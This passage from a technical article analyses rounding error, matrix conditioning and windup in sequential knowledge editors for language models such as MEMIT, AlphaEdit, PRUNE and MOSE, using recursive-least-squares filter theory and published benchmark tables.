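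The decay result holds for small errors, because its proof drops products of errors. Liavas and Regalia kept those terms and worked out how much precision is enough. With that precision, and with bounded keys that keep covering every direction, the accumulated error stays bounded and P stays positive definite. The allowed rounding error shrinks in proportion to 1 − φ, so the guarantee doesn't extend to φ = 1, the case that matches a batch-equivalent editor.

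In a test of the theory, every result was cut to a fixed number of binary digits. With 20 digits, the error stayed within the predicted bound. With 11, the error looked steady for a while and then jumped, and P lost its positive definiteness at each jump. The filter recovered each time, as in the repeated-key example, but the error could jump again. float16 also has 11 digits and bfloat16 has 8, but the precision a filter needs depends on its data and on φ, so this test doesn't establish how many digits an editor needs.

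Forgetting makes asymmetry in P worse. *Numerical Aspects of Different Kalman Filter Implementations* (Verhaegen and Van Dooren, 1986) showed that the asymmetric part of the error in P passes from step to step through the transition matrix of the system being tracked, and grows if that system is unstable. A forgetting factor φ acts like an unstable transition matrix because the filter divides P by φ at every step. With φ = 0.999, an uncorrected asymmetry grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 steps.

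An editor without forgetting is on the boundary, where existing asymmetry stays the same size but new rounding errors can add to it. Verhaegen and Van Dooren tested a boundary case, a flight-path problem whose transition matrix had a largest eigenvalue of exactly 1.0. They ran the filter in single precision and treated the double-precision result as exact. The error in P diverged, and nearly all of it was asymmetry.

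Verhaegen (1989), in *Round-off error propagation in four generally applicable, recursive, least-squares-estimation schemes*, extended the theory to four common forms of recursive least squares and checked it by experiment. Yang (1994), in *A note on the error propagation analysis of recursive least squares algorithms*, set out to correct some mistakes in the published analyses.

The computer rounds W after each addition, so errors accumulate in the weights even if P is perfect. In the recursion, the product of the error in W and A stays constant when φ = 1, so an old error shrinks only as fast as A grows. MEMIT's A₀ has the weight of 15,000 average keys. Adding 10,000 more brings A to 25,000, so an error from the first edit is still 60 per cent of its original size at the end. Later errors fade even less, and the total grows roughly like a random walk.

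Adali and Ardalan (1991), in *Analysis of a stabilization technique for the fixed-point prewindowed RLS algorithm*, describe this random walk in filters without forgetting and derive a stabilised version. *Convergence and fixed-point roundoff error analysis of the RLS algorithm* shows that the error from weight rounding is proportional to the filter's time constant, roughly the number of past steps it still takes into account, and becomes unbounded at φ = 1. Ardalan (1986), in *Floating-point error analysis of recursive least-squares and least-mean-squares adaptive filters*, found that the same additions can even cause exponential divergence when φ = 1.

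By contrast, Ardalan found that errors in calculating the correction have only a temporary effect. This may be less true of editing. A filter tracking a fixed quantity measures it repeatedly, so later measurements repair a slightly wrong correction. An editor usually writes each fact once, and later edits repair a mistake only if their keys happen to overlap with that fact's key in the right way.

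### Three implementations of one editor

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of rounding directly. They took the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT and implemented it in three ways, all with float32 for the weight-matrix calculations:

1. The *recursive inverse* updates P with the Sherman–Morrison formula and adds each change to the current weights.
2. The *fresh inverse* adds each key to A and inverts A again at every edit, but still adds each change to the current weights.
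3. The *batch form* keeps A and a second running sum, B = Σ r⁰kᵀ, where r⁰ is the residual on the original weights. At each edit it computes W₀ + BA⁻¹, so it never builds on weights that it has already rounded.

They compared all three with an ordinary batch editor. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Implementation | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | zsRE, 2,000 edits | zsRE, 10,000 edits |
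|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch editor | 97.6 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Recursive inverse | 95.3 | 81.2 | 91.5 | 83.9 |
| Fresh inverse, recursive weights | 96.9 | 88.2 | 94.1 | 88.1 |
| Batch form | 97.6 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 90.9 |

On CounterFact, the recursive inverse is 2.3 points behind the batch editor after 2,000 edits and 10.1 points behind after 10,000. Inverting A from scratch recovers 7 of those 10.1 points, so most of the loss comes from updating P recursively. On zsRE, the final gap is 7.0 points, and inverting from scratch recovers 4.2 of them.

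Rounding error mainly damages the edits themselves. After 10,000 zsRE edits, generality was 79.5 per cent with the recursive inverse and 84.5 per cent with the batch editor, while locality was nearly the same, at 37.1 and 37.2 per cent. On CounterFact, locality was slightly worse with the recursive inverse, at 7.2 per cent against 8.8.

The 3-point gap that remains with a fresh inverse is more likely to come from errors in the computed inverse than from rounding W after each addition. An ill-conditioned A can greatly magnify errors in the inverse, and they enter the weights with every edit. Rounding W probably doesn't explain the gap, because a typical weight in the edited layers of Qwen3-8B is about 0.03, and 10,000 float32 roundings in random directions would move it by only about two millionths of its value.

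The batch form and the batch editor invert almost the same float32 matrix, so they make almost the same rounding errors, which helps explain their perfect agreement. The experiment shows how far the recursive versions drift from a float32 batch solution, but comparing them with exact arithmetic would need a run in float64.

Even so, the results make rounding an unlikely explanation for most published collapses. History-agnostic MEMIT uses the same λC throughout and has no recursive inverse in which error could build up, yet it fails within a few hundred updates. A direct implementation of AlphaEdit solves its system again at each edit, so the fresh-inverse row is the closest comparison. In that row, rounding lowers the zsRE score by 2.8 points after 10,000 updates. A loss of that size would explain very little of the gap of more than 50 points between AlphaEdit's zsRE scores on Llama-3 with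 single edits and with batches of 100. However, the model and the editor's objective differ between the two experiments, and a run in a coarser format could lose more.

### The fastest version is the least accurate

The reported speed and the best accuracy come from different implementations. Liu and colleagues used the recursive inverse to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 9 hours. Their main scores for Qwen3-8B match those of the batch form, for which they give no running time.

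If the batch form updates the weights after every edit, it probably takes at least 16 to 18 hours. Editors that invert a matrix for each edit take that long, and the batch form also has to multiply B by the inverse. If the accuracy gap on Llama-3 is similar to the one on Qwen3, the choice on CounterFact is therefore between saving nearly half the time and keeping about 10 more edits in every 100.

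### What bfloat16 does to small changes

Language models often use 16-bit formats to save memory. bfloat16 covers about the same range of sizes as float32, but it has only 8 binary digits of precision. The gaps between neighbouring numbers grow with the numbers themselves:

| Format | Binary digits | Gap near 0.02 | Gap near 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 0.0000000019 | 0.001 |
| float16 | 11 | 0.000015 | 8 |
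| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.00012 | 64 |

With ordinary rounding, a weight doesn't change if the increment added to it is less than half the gap between adjacent representable numbers. For example, adding 0.00005 to a bfloat16 weight of 0.02 leaves it at 0.02, even after 1,000 additions that should raise it to 0.07. Ardalan's analysis includes conditions under which a filter stops updating its weights, and small increments have the same effect on a language model's weights.

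The norms that Liu and colleagues report for Qwen3-8B give a rough estimate of the size of real increments. The squared norm of layer 4 rose by about 16,000 between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits. If each update was roughly perpendicular to the weights it changed, the 50 million entries of that matrix moved by about 0.0002 per edit (root mean square), or only one and a half bfloat16 gaps for a typical weight. Each update also changes some rows and columns much more than others, so many entries would move by less than half a gap, and their change would be rounded away entirely.

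Storing the Gram matrix in bfloat16 would be worse. Along one direction in key space, scaled so that an average key adds 1 to A, the entry starts at λ = 15,000, which bfloat16 stores as 14,976. Adding 1 gives 14,977, which rounds back to 14,976. After 10,000 such edits the entry should be 25,000, but it is still 14,976. Rounding has removed the effect of the formula's history term, so the editor has become nearly history-agnostic.

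Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by using float32 for the matrix calculations. The timing run used bfloat16 only to extract keys and values. This can make each entry wrong by up to 0.4 per cent, but the error doesn't build up in the recursion because A, the residual and the gain can all use the same rounded key.

An editor can also keep its working copy of W in float32 and make a bfloat16 copy when the model needs to run. Each weight in that copy is then rounded to bfloat16 only once, however many edits came before.

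### Safer ways to compute the same thing

The simplest repair is to keep P symmetric, either by averaging it with its transpose after every step or by computing only its upper half and copying that to the lower half. In Verhaegen and Van Dooren's boundary case, averaging stopped the divergence. But it can't restore positive definiteness. In the one-weight example, P is the single number −8, which averaging leaves unchanged.

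The *Joseph form* replaces the subtraction with a sum of two terms, neither of which can be negative in exact arithmetic:

$$P_t=(I-g_tk_t^{\top})\,P_{t-1}\,(I-g_tk_t^{\top})^{\top}+g_tg_t^{\top}$$

For P = 94,906,280 and a key of 1, the gain rounds to 1, so the first term is 0 and the second is 1. The new P is therefore 1, whereas the usual formula gave −8. The Joseph form also stopped the divergence on the flight-path problem, even though P was no longer exactly symmetric. The Joseph form's errors were still about ten times those of square-root filters.

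A *square-root filter*, which J. E. Potter proposed in 1963, stores a triangular matrix S with P = SSᵀ. For any key, kᵀPk is then the squared length of Sᵀk, so P can't acquire a negative eigenvalue. The information version stores a triangular T with A = TᵀT. To add an edit, the filter attaches kᵀ to T as an extra row and restores the triangular shape with a QR decomposition, whose rotations and reflections preserve lengths and so don't magnify errors already in the matrix.

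Engineers often claimed that square-root filters also compute the gain more accurately. Verhaegen and Van Dooren found that this depends on the system. When the system's largest eigenvalue was 0.9, the conventional filter computed the gain about as accurately as the square-root filters, and only its P was less accurate. At 1.0, the value that applies to an editor without forgetting, square-root filters were more accurate than even the symmetrised conventional filter.

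Some square-root methods are much less accurate than others. The Chandrasekhar filter saves time by updating only the change in P from one step to the next. Its errors in both P and the gain were about 100 times those of the other square-root filters when the starting covariance was nonzero, as it is in every editor.

Updating a triangular factor after one edit takes a number of operations proportional to the square of the key length, as does updating the inverse recursively. But the rotations depend on each other, so they may run slowly on graphics processors, which work best on large independent calculations. RLSEdit factorises the small matrix H for each batch, but it still updates P by subtraction, so the risk of cancellation remains.

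*Newton–Schulz correction* repairs a computed inverse that has already drifted. For a matrix A with computed inverse P, it measures the error E = I − PA and replaces P with P + EP. The new error is E², so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, but an error of 0.8 only falls to 0.64. If E is too large, the correction makes P worse. *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates* (Stotsky, 2025) used single correction steps to keep the size of E below 0.8 while estimating signals in a power grid. Part of the drift in that work came from a deliberate simplification of the recursion, not from rounding.

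Newton–Schulz has little advantage for an editor over inverting A again. It needs A as well as P, and its two large matrix products take at least twice as much arithmetic as the inversion. Its main advantage is that graphics processors multiply matrices very efficiently.

Liu and colleagues tested recomputation as a remedy on an editor. Their fresh-inverse version computes a new inverse at every edit, the most frequent form of recomputation, and it still ended about 3 points below the batch editor on both datasets. Inverting A again only every few hundred edits would probably leave at least as large a gap, because it repairs P but not the errors already in W. To remove the errors in W as well, an editor has to keep B and rebuild W from the original weights.

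Rebuilding W doesn't have to be slow. Liu and colleagues' method computes the keys and residuals from the original model, so the editor can process each new fact without the current weights. It can add each edit to A and B as it arrives and solve for W only when someone needs the updated model. If the inversions for all five layers take 3 seconds in total, solving once every 100 edits would take about 5 minutes over 10,000 edits, plus the time to multiply by B.

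## What happens when the matrices become ill-conditioned?

An ill-conditioned Gram matrix makes updates inaccurate because small rounding errors in the matrix become large errors in the gain, a problem familiar to filtering engineers. Papers on editing more often plot the condition number of the edited weights W, which tends to rise sharply before a model collapses. But an editor never has to solve a linear system with W, and the rise may only reflect weights that have grown too large. Below, κ(A) is the condition number of the Gram matrix and κ(W) is that of the weights.

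### A condition number of one million

An editor finds the gain g by solving Ag = k. A relative error in A can cause a relative error in g about κ(A) times as large. Rounding a number to float32 changes it by up to 6 parts in 100 million, so with κ(A) = 10⁶ the error in g can reach 6 per cent, which leaves about one reliable digit.

A matrix with 1 in both diagonal entries and 1 − ε in the other two, where ε is 0.000002, has eigenvalues 2 − ε and ε, so its condition number is about a million. float32 numbers just below 1 are 0.00000006 apart, so storing the matrix rounds 1 − ε and changes ε to 0.00000203. The largest eigenvalue of the inverse should be 500,000, but the stored matrix gives about 493,000, an error of 1.3 per cent. Solving with the stored matrix adds further errors.

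In float64, the same condition number leaves about ten digits. In bfloat16, the possible error passes 100 per cent once κ(A) exceeds 256.

The errors fall mostly in directions that the stored keys rarely use, because the inverse is largest there. The outputs for familiar text are therefore affected much less than the weights. The error in the outputs for stored keys, relative to the largest shift that a gain of the same length could cause, grows only with the square root of κ(A) and is about 0.006 per cent for a condition number of a million. A later fact is at greater risk if its key points in a rarely used direction. This may be why rounding in the float32 experiments made some edits fail but hardly affected locality.

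### Crowded directions and empty ones

κ(A) is large when the keys use some directions far more than others. If A starts as the identity and 10,000 edits share a single key of length 1, the eigenvalue in that direction rises to 10,001 while the others stay at 1.

Different edits can share a key. For example, edits to the capital and the currency of Malaysia use the same key because both facts have the same subject. Liu and colleagues list facts about the same subject among the field's open problems because such edits can overwrite each other.

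Nearly identical keys also cause trouble. Two keys of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9999 are only 0.014 apart. To map them to targets that differ by 1, the matrix must stretch that difference by a factor of about 71, so its norm must be at least that large.

An editor that fits every fact exactly also has to invert the matrix of overlaps between the keys in a batch. This matrix has a condition number of about 20,000 for these two keys, and it has no inverse if the keys are identical. By default, EMMET adds 0.1 to the diagonal of its overlap matrix. In this example, that would lower the condition number to 21, but the fit would no longer be exact.

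Hardly any key uses the directions at the other end of the scale. The preserved-key term λC covers many of these directions, but raising λ doesn't make C itself better conditioned, since it multiplies the largest and smallest eigenvalues by the same factor.

A *ridge term* adds the same number to every eigenvalue of A. If the eigenvalues run from 0.001 to 10,000, κ(A) is ten million, and a ridge of 1 lowers it to about 10,000. The ridge also weakens edits to unusual keys. For a key of length 1 in the weakest direction, a soft edit closes 99.9 per cent of the residual without the ridge and only about half of it with the ridge.

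RLSEdit has both terms. Wang, Lyu and colleagues report that removing the anchor penalty can make the system ill-conditioned in long runs, but they give no condition numbers. Their claim is easy to explain for Qwen2.5-7B, where they set the ridge to zero, because without the anchor only the edit keys would be left in A. Keys in that model have 18,944 entries, so A would have no inverse after 10,000 edits with one key each.

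The claim is less obvious for Llama-3-8B. Its ridge is λ² = 9, so no eigenvalue can fall below 9 with or without the anchor. The anchor's weight, μ² = 400 million, raises the largest eigenvalues. If the anchor keys' Gram matrix had eigenvalues ranging from 0 to 1, A would start with a condition number of about 44 million with the anchor and 1 without it. Removing the anchor could improve the conditioning on Llama-3, but it would also leave the model's old outputs with much less protection.

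Wang, Lyu and colleagues also give a version of RLSEdit that stores the triangular factor T instead of forming A, as a square-root filter does. The condition number of T is the square root of κ(A), so if κ(A) is a million, T's condition number is a thousand, and float32 keeps about four digits instead of one. The benefit is smaller when the edits fit badly, because the error then includes a term that grows with κ(A) itself and with the size of the misfit.

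The stability proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that A stays well-conditioned, but only in a loose sense. Its constants C_k and α limit the condition number of the keys' average outer product to C_k²/α. In Llama-3, that limit is at least 14,336 and could be far higher.

Conditioning doesn't have to get worse as edits accumulate. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), the editor rescales its inputs using a running covariance matrix, whose condition number fell early in the run and then levelled off.

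### AlphaEdit's cut-off

MEMIT's update depends on every eigenvalue of C, including tiny ones that are hard to estimate from a sample of text. AlphaEdit uses the eigenvalues only to decide which directions to allow edits in, and then treats all of those directions alike. Before the first edit, the matrix it inverts is a multiple of the identity, so its condition number is 1, the lowest possible.

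That multiple of the identity is AlphaEdit's ridge. Without it, the matrix would have no inverse. Liu and colleagues use the default ridge of 10 in their experiments.

The cut-off determines how much of each key the editor can use. Suppose the part of a key that lies in open directions has a squared length of 10. With a ridge of 10, a first edit removes half of the residual. If a lower cut-off halves the length of that part, its squared length falls to 2.5 and the edit removes only 20 per cent. A lower cut-off also makes it harder to tell apart two names that differ mainly in closed directions. A higher cut-off avoids these problems, but each edit then changes the preserved outputs more.

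The boundary between open and closed directions is somewhat arbitrary. If the eigenvalues decline smoothly, many will lie close to the cut-off, and a different sample of text would move some of them across it. Rounding matters less, because the error in small eigenvalues computed in float32 is at most roughly 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the largest eigenvalue. A cut-off of 0.01 is therefore safe from rounding unless the largest eigenvalue is around 100,000 or more.

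The way AlphaEdit's formula is usually written can also make its matrix worse conditioned than it needs to be. The formula inverts KKᵀΠ + I, which isn't symmetric. Suppose a single key has a component of 1 in an open direction and 100 in a closed one. In those two directions, the matrices are

$$KK^{\top}\Pi+I=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\100&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Pi KK^{\top}\Pi+I=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

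The two matrices have condition numbers of about 5,000 and 2, but they give the same weight change in exact arithmetic because the entry of 100 cancels when the editor multiplies by KᵀΠ. The symmetric form, which appears in Liu and colleagues' derivation, does not rely on that cancellation.

### PRUNE and the condition number of the weights

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, argue that a rising κ(W) is what limits sequential editing. They consider a pair that the original matrix stores, Wk = v, and ask how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the same value. For a full-rank matrix with more columns than rows, their bound for one edit becomes

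$$\frac{\|\Delta k\|}{\|k\|}\le\hat\kappa\,\frac{\|E_1\|}{\|W\|}+\Psi\!\left(\hat\kappa\,\frac{E_2}{\|W\|}\right),\qquad \hat\kappa\le\frac{\kappa(W)}{1-\kappa(W)\,\|E_1\|/\|W\|}$$

The norm is the largest singular value. E₁ is the part of the edit in key directions that affect W's output, and E₂ is the part in directions that don't. The function Ψ(F) = ‖F‖/√(1+‖F‖²) grows with the size of F but stays below 1. The bound holds only if the denominator on the right is positive.

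They then edited LLaMA-2-7B on CounterFact with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an editor that uses a trained network instead of a closed formula. With all three, κ(W) rose rapidly as edits accumulated. The largest singular value of W kept growing while the smallest barely changed. The largest singular value of the *total change* to the weights grew as follows:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.25 | 7.46 |
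| 50 | 11.38 | 15.63 |
| 100 | 15.62 | 23.39 |
| 200 | 57.61 | 935 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the 201st edit probably disturbs the model much more than the first. Their theorem doesn't support this unless the edits themselves get larger. κ(W) is σ_max/σ_min, and ‖W‖ is σ_max, so the largest singular value cancels:

$$\hat\kappa\,\frac{\|E_1\|}{\|W\|}\le\frac{\|E_1\|}{\sigma_{\min}-\|E_1\|}$$

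The same cancellation happens in the other term. If σ_min is 0.01 and the edit has a size of 0.001, the right-hand side is 11 per cent whether σ_max is 10 or 1,000, although κ(W) is a hundred times larger in the second case. For an edit of a given size, the right-hand side depends only on σ_min, which hardly changes in the paper's own measurements.

The theorem also describes a change in the key, but in the model the key stays fixed, as Ma and colleagues note in their analysis of ROME, which changes only one matrix. The output changes instead, by ΔWk, and this expression does not contain the condition number. The theorem further assumes that k is the shortest key that gives v. Keys in LLaMA-2-7B have 11,008 entries and values have 4,096, so W maps at least 6,912 independent directions to zero. The shortest key has no component in any of these directions, but real keys probably do.

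Their remedy, PRUNE, works better than its theory. It takes the singular values of the total change and compresses any that exceed the largest singular value of the original matrix:

$$\hat\sigma\;\to\;\sigma_{\max}(W_0)+\log_a\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sigma_{\max}(W_0)}$$

The logarithm's base, a, determines how strongly the singular values are compressed. The natural logarithm, which is the setting for MEMIT on LLaMA-2, would reduce MEMIT's value of 935 to 14.5 if the original matrix's largest singular value were 10.

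After 100 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2 with plain MEMIT, scores on tests such as summarisation and question answering had fallen almost to zero. With PRUNE, they stayed close to the unedited model's. For 500 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, compressing once at the end gave 56.8 per cent success, while compressing repeatedly during the run gave 84.6 per cent.

These runs cover at most a few hundred edits. Liu and colleagues added PRUNE and three similar methods to AlphaEdit without its history term, and this delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits. In their tests, PRUNE took 28 hours to make 10,000 edits, compared with 16 for MEMIT. They also point out that the theory treats edits one at a time and doesn't track how the weights change over the sequence.

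### MOSE rotates the weights

MOSE (Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing) keeps κ(W) constant by design. Instead of adding a change to W, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiply W on the left by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Since QᵀQ = I,

$$\|QW\|_F^2=\operatorname{tr}(W^{\top}Q^{\top}QW)=\operatorname{tr}(W^{\top}W)=\|W\|_F^2$$

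The singular values stay the same too, so κ(W) can't change, however many edits follow.

To choose Q, MOSE minimises the usual preservation-memorisation objective with QW in place of the edited matrix:

$$\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\;\lambda\|QWK_0-WK_0\|_F^2+\|QWK_1-V_1\|_F^2$$

This is an *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, and it has a closed-form solution. The editor computes M = λWK₀(WK₀)ᵀ + V₁(WK₁)ᵀ, finds its singular value decomposition M = USZᵀ, and sets Q = UZᵀ. As written, the objective has no term for earlier edit keys, so MOSE is history-agnostic.

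A rotation is much less flexible than an added matrix. If W returns (1, 0) for a key and the target is (0, 2), the best rotation gives (0, 1), which has the right direction but half the length. Rotations also preserve the angles between outputs, so MOSE can't separate two subjects whose outputs coincide. In Llama-3-8B, Q has about 8.4 million free parameters, compared with 58.7 million entries in W.

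Despite this, Xu and colleagues report better scores than AlphaEdit's after 4,000 single CounterFact edits. The figures are per cent:

| Model | Editor | Success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | PRUNE | 78.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | MOSE | 98.9 | 98.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRUNE | 81.2 | 78.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 95.2 | 92.4 | 84.2 |
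| Qwen2.5-7B | MOSE | 99.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 |

Over 500 updates of ten facts each, MOSE reached 94.2 per cent success on Llama-3, and AlphaEdit reached 82.2 per cent. According to Xu and colleagues, MOSE also kept 95.7 per cent of the models' general abilities. An edit took about 18.6 seconds with MOSE and 18.5 seconds with AlphaEdit.

It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from the rotations. MOSE also chooses a layer for each fact, based on how strongly the layer responds and how large a change it would need, then edits that layer and its two neighbours. When Xu and colleagues made MOSE edit one fixed layer instead, it performed worst of the three versions they tried. A fairer comparison would give AlphaEdit the same choice of layers.

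Some of the scores should also be read with caution. Xu and colleagues define locality by comparing each model with the one just before the latest edit, which can hide slow drift from the original. ROME scored zero on both models while EMMET scored 64 per cent on Llama-3, although their formulas are nearly the same for single edits, so implementation details evidently make a large difference in this comparison. PRUNE's 79 per cent after 4,000 edits is hard to reconcile with the few hundred extra edits that Liu and colleagues found.

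### Cause or side effect?

Neither PRUNE nor MOSE shows that a high κ(W) causes collapse. PRUNE reduces κ(W), the norm of the weights and the size of the total change, while MOSE holds both κ(W) and the norm fixed. Either method could work because it controls the norm rather than κ(W).

Growing weights are enough to explain the rise in κ(W). *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth in the expected squared norm under repeated ROME-style edits. If the smallest singular value stays constant, κ(W) rises in proportion to the largest.

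Simple changes to a matrix can separate the two quantities. Suppose W has singular values between 0.01 and 10:

| Change to W | κ(W) | Norm | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the smallest singular value to 0.00001 | Rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Almost unchanged | Shift by less than 0.01 times the key's length |
| Double every entry | Unchanged | Doubles | Double in length |
| Apply a random rotation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Point in unrelated directions |

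Reducing the smallest singular value enough to make κ(W) a thousand times larger should do almost no harm, so a high κ(W) is not enough to break a model. A layer's memory can also be scrambled while κ(W) stays constant. For example, a random rotation doesn't change κ(W), but in 4,096 dimensions it leaves almost every output nearly perpendicular to the original.

Xu and colleagues applied a series of random rotations to Llama-3-8B's weights and found that the norm and κ(W) stayed constant, as they must mathematically. They plotted only those two quantities. Testing the rotated model's general abilities as well would have shown whether a model can be damaged while both stay stable.

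Another possibility is that collapse depends on the directions of the singular vectors. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links a model's general abilities to the dominant singular directions of its feed-forward matrices, and attributes collapse to edits that gradually corrupt those directions. MOSE rotates every output of the layer, which changes the directions on the output side. It may still work because its preservation term keeps each rotation small.

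Running MOSE with different values of λ would test this. A lower λ allows larger rotations, while the norm and κ(W) stay exactly the same. If the model then collapsed sooner, neither quantity could be the reason.

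## Does the editor become oversensitive, or does it stop learning?

A recursive filter can fail in two opposite ways over a long run. If it discounts old data with a forgetting factor, it can suffer windup, where a tiny error causes a huge correction. If it never discounts anything, its gain shrinks until new data barely change the estimate. Standard closed-form editors have no forgetting factor, so strict windup can't occur in them. Editors that keep their history do have a shrinking gain, which matters most when someone needs to change the same fact again. Neither failure matches the measured results well, because after thousands of edits models perform best on the newest facts and worst on the oldest.

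### How windup happens

A filter with a forgetting factor φ multiplies the old Gram matrix by φ at every step, then adds the new key:

$$A_t=\varphi A_{t-1}+k_tk_t^{\top},\qquad P_t=\frac{1}{\varphi}\left(P_{t-1}-\frac{P_{t-1}k_tk_t^{\top}P_{t-1}}{\varphi+k_t^{\top}P_{t-1}k_t}\right)$$

New information replaces what the filter discounts only in directions that the keys use. In any other direction, P therefore grows by a factor of 1/φ at every step. With φ = 0.99, it is about 23,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

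Suppose a filter has two weights, each starting with P = 1, and receives the key (1, 0) for 1,000 steps. P for the first weight settles at 0.01, where new data balance the forgetting, while P for the second climbs to about 23,000. If the next key is (1, 0.01) and the output is wrong by 0.1, the filter changes the second weight by about 7. If P for that weight were still 1, the change would be 0.001.

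Goel, Bruce and Bernstein (2020), in *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting*, set out how P behaves with and without forgetting:

| Keys | No forgetting (φ = 1) | Forgetting (φ < 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep covering every direction | P shrinks to zero | P stays bounded |
| Leave some directions unused | P stays bounded, and shrinks to zero only in some directions | P grows without limit in the unused directions |

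They also prove that, without noise, the prediction error goes to zero in all four cases. A filter can therefore wind up while its predictions look perfect, because its keys stay in directions it has already seen.

Noise or limited precision then exposes the problem. In one of their simulations, a filter with φ = 0.999 estimated ten coefficients from a signal with three frequencies, which carried information about only six directions. P became so ill-conditioned that rounding errors made the estimate diverge. Engineers usually choose φ between 0.99 and 0.9999 by trial and error, and the results can be extremely sensitive to the choice.

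### How engineers prevent it

One cure is *directional forgetting*, which discounts old information only where new data can replace it. Lai and Bernstein (2024), in *SIFt-RLS*, split the Gram matrix into a part that the current data inform and a part that they don't, and apply φ only to the first. For a single key, the matrices just before the new data enter are

$$\bar A=A-(1-\varphi)\frac{Akk^{\top}A}{k^{\top}Ak},\qquad \bar P=P+\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}\,\frac{kk^{\top}}{k^{\top}Ak}$$

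The formula for P adds a term only along k, so P can't keep growing in unused directions. Lai and Bernstein prove that P stays between fixed limits even if the keys never cover the whole space. Their algorithm first drops very weak components of the data to keep the calculation numerically stable.

The version from Goel and colleagues decomposes A into its singular directions, measures how much of the new data lies along each, and forgets only where that amount exceeds a threshold. In the ten-coefficient problem, this kept both P and the estimate bounded, but the estimate still missed the true coefficients because the data didn't contain enough information to determine them. Using this version in an editor would require a lot of computation, because decomposing A at every step takes on the order of d_k³ operations, which RLSEdit's recursion avoids.

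Directional forgetting also tends to converge more slowly than ordinary forgetting, as Shin and Lee (2020), in *A New Exponential Forgetting Algorithm for Recursive Least-Squares Parameter Estimation*, point out. They forget in every direction but add a small constant back each time:

$$A_t=\varphi A_{t-1}+\delta I+k_tk_t^{\top}$$

With φ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, no eigenvalue of A can fall below 1 if all of them start above it. Simulations of wing rock, a rolling oscillation in aircraft, were consistent with the analysis.

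*Variable-rate forgetting* changes φ over time, so the filter can forget quickly when data are plentiful and slowly when they are scarce. This doesn't solve the problem if some directions receive plenty of data and others receive none. *Covariance resetting* returns P to a chosen value whenever some condition holds. Lai and Bernstein also describe a gradual version in their earlier survey of forgetting methods, called *exponential resetting*:

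$$A_t=\varphi A_{t-1}+(1-\varphi)A_\infty+k_tk_t^{\top}$$

If data stop arriving, A returns to A_∞ instead of shrinking to zero.

### Why standard editors don't wind up

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and RLSEdit have no forgetting factor in their formulas. In RLSEdit, each edit only adds to A, so in exact arithmetic P can never grow in any direction. With λ = 3, the setting for Llama-3, P starts at no more than 1/9 in any direction, so it stays within that limit for the whole run.

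Adding ordinary forgetting to an editor would be risky because φ would also discount the preserved keys. MEMIT gives these keys the weight of 15,000 average keys. With φ = 0.99, that weight would fall to 0.65 of one key after 1,000 single edits. Even with φ = 0.9999, it would fall to about 5,500 keys after 10,000 edits. New edits couldn't make up for the loss, because at φ = 0.99 the filter effectively retains only about the last 100 keys, while the key space of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 directions.

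Some editors discount old edits in another way. Wang, Sun and colleagues train HiEdit, a neural network that produces weight changes, with a loss that covers the current edit and several earlier ones, counting older edits less. This discount affects what the network learns to do, but HiEdit has no Gram matrix that could wind up.

Repeated MEMIT is closer to covariance resetting, since it returns P to the same value before every edit. Exponential resetting connects it to batch-equivalent editing. If A_∞ is the preserved part A₀, the recursion gives

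$$A_t=A_0+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varphi^{\,t-i}k_ik_i^{\top}$$

With φ = 1, this is the Gram matrix of a batch-equivalent editor. As φ approaches 0, it becomes that of repeated MEMIT. Values in between gradually reduce the weight of old edits but keep the preserved keys at full weight. P never exceeds the inverse of A₀, so no value of φ causes windup.

Repeated MEMIT therefore keeps P within fixed limits throughout a run, as the classical advice recommends, and still ruins models within a few hundred single edits. Its sensitivity neither grows nor falls during the run. The convergence theorem in Lai and Bernstein's survey requires bounded P, but it also assumes that one fixed set of true weights produced all the measurements and that the keys keep covering every direction. A stream of edits satisfies neither assumption.

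An editor can still be very sensitive in some directions from the start. Wikipedia keys have only small components in the weakest directions of C, so MEMIT's P is already very large there before the first edit. An edit whose key has a component in one of those directions can therefore change the weights a lot. The same edit would have been just as dangerous at the beginning of the run, so the damage is not windup, though it might look like it.

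### Shrinking gain and divergence

When a filter without forgetting measures the same quantity repeatedly, each new reading counts for less. If the starting estimate has negligible weight, the hundredth reading moves the estimate only 1 per cent of the way to the measured value. Goel and colleagues show that, when the data have no noise, the error falls in proportion to 1/t without forgetting and geometrically with it. For one weight with P = 1 and a constant key of 1, reducing the error to a thousandth of its starting value takes 999 steps without forgetting and about 240 with φ = 0.99.

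Slow correction does little harm if the true value is constant, but the filter's estimate can lag behind a value that changes. Suppose the true value starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per step, while the filter is designed for a constant value. After 1,000 steps the true value is 10, but the estimate is the average of all the readings, about 5. If the measurement noise has a variance of 1, the filter's calculated standard error is 0.03 at that point, and it keeps shrinking as the actual error grows.

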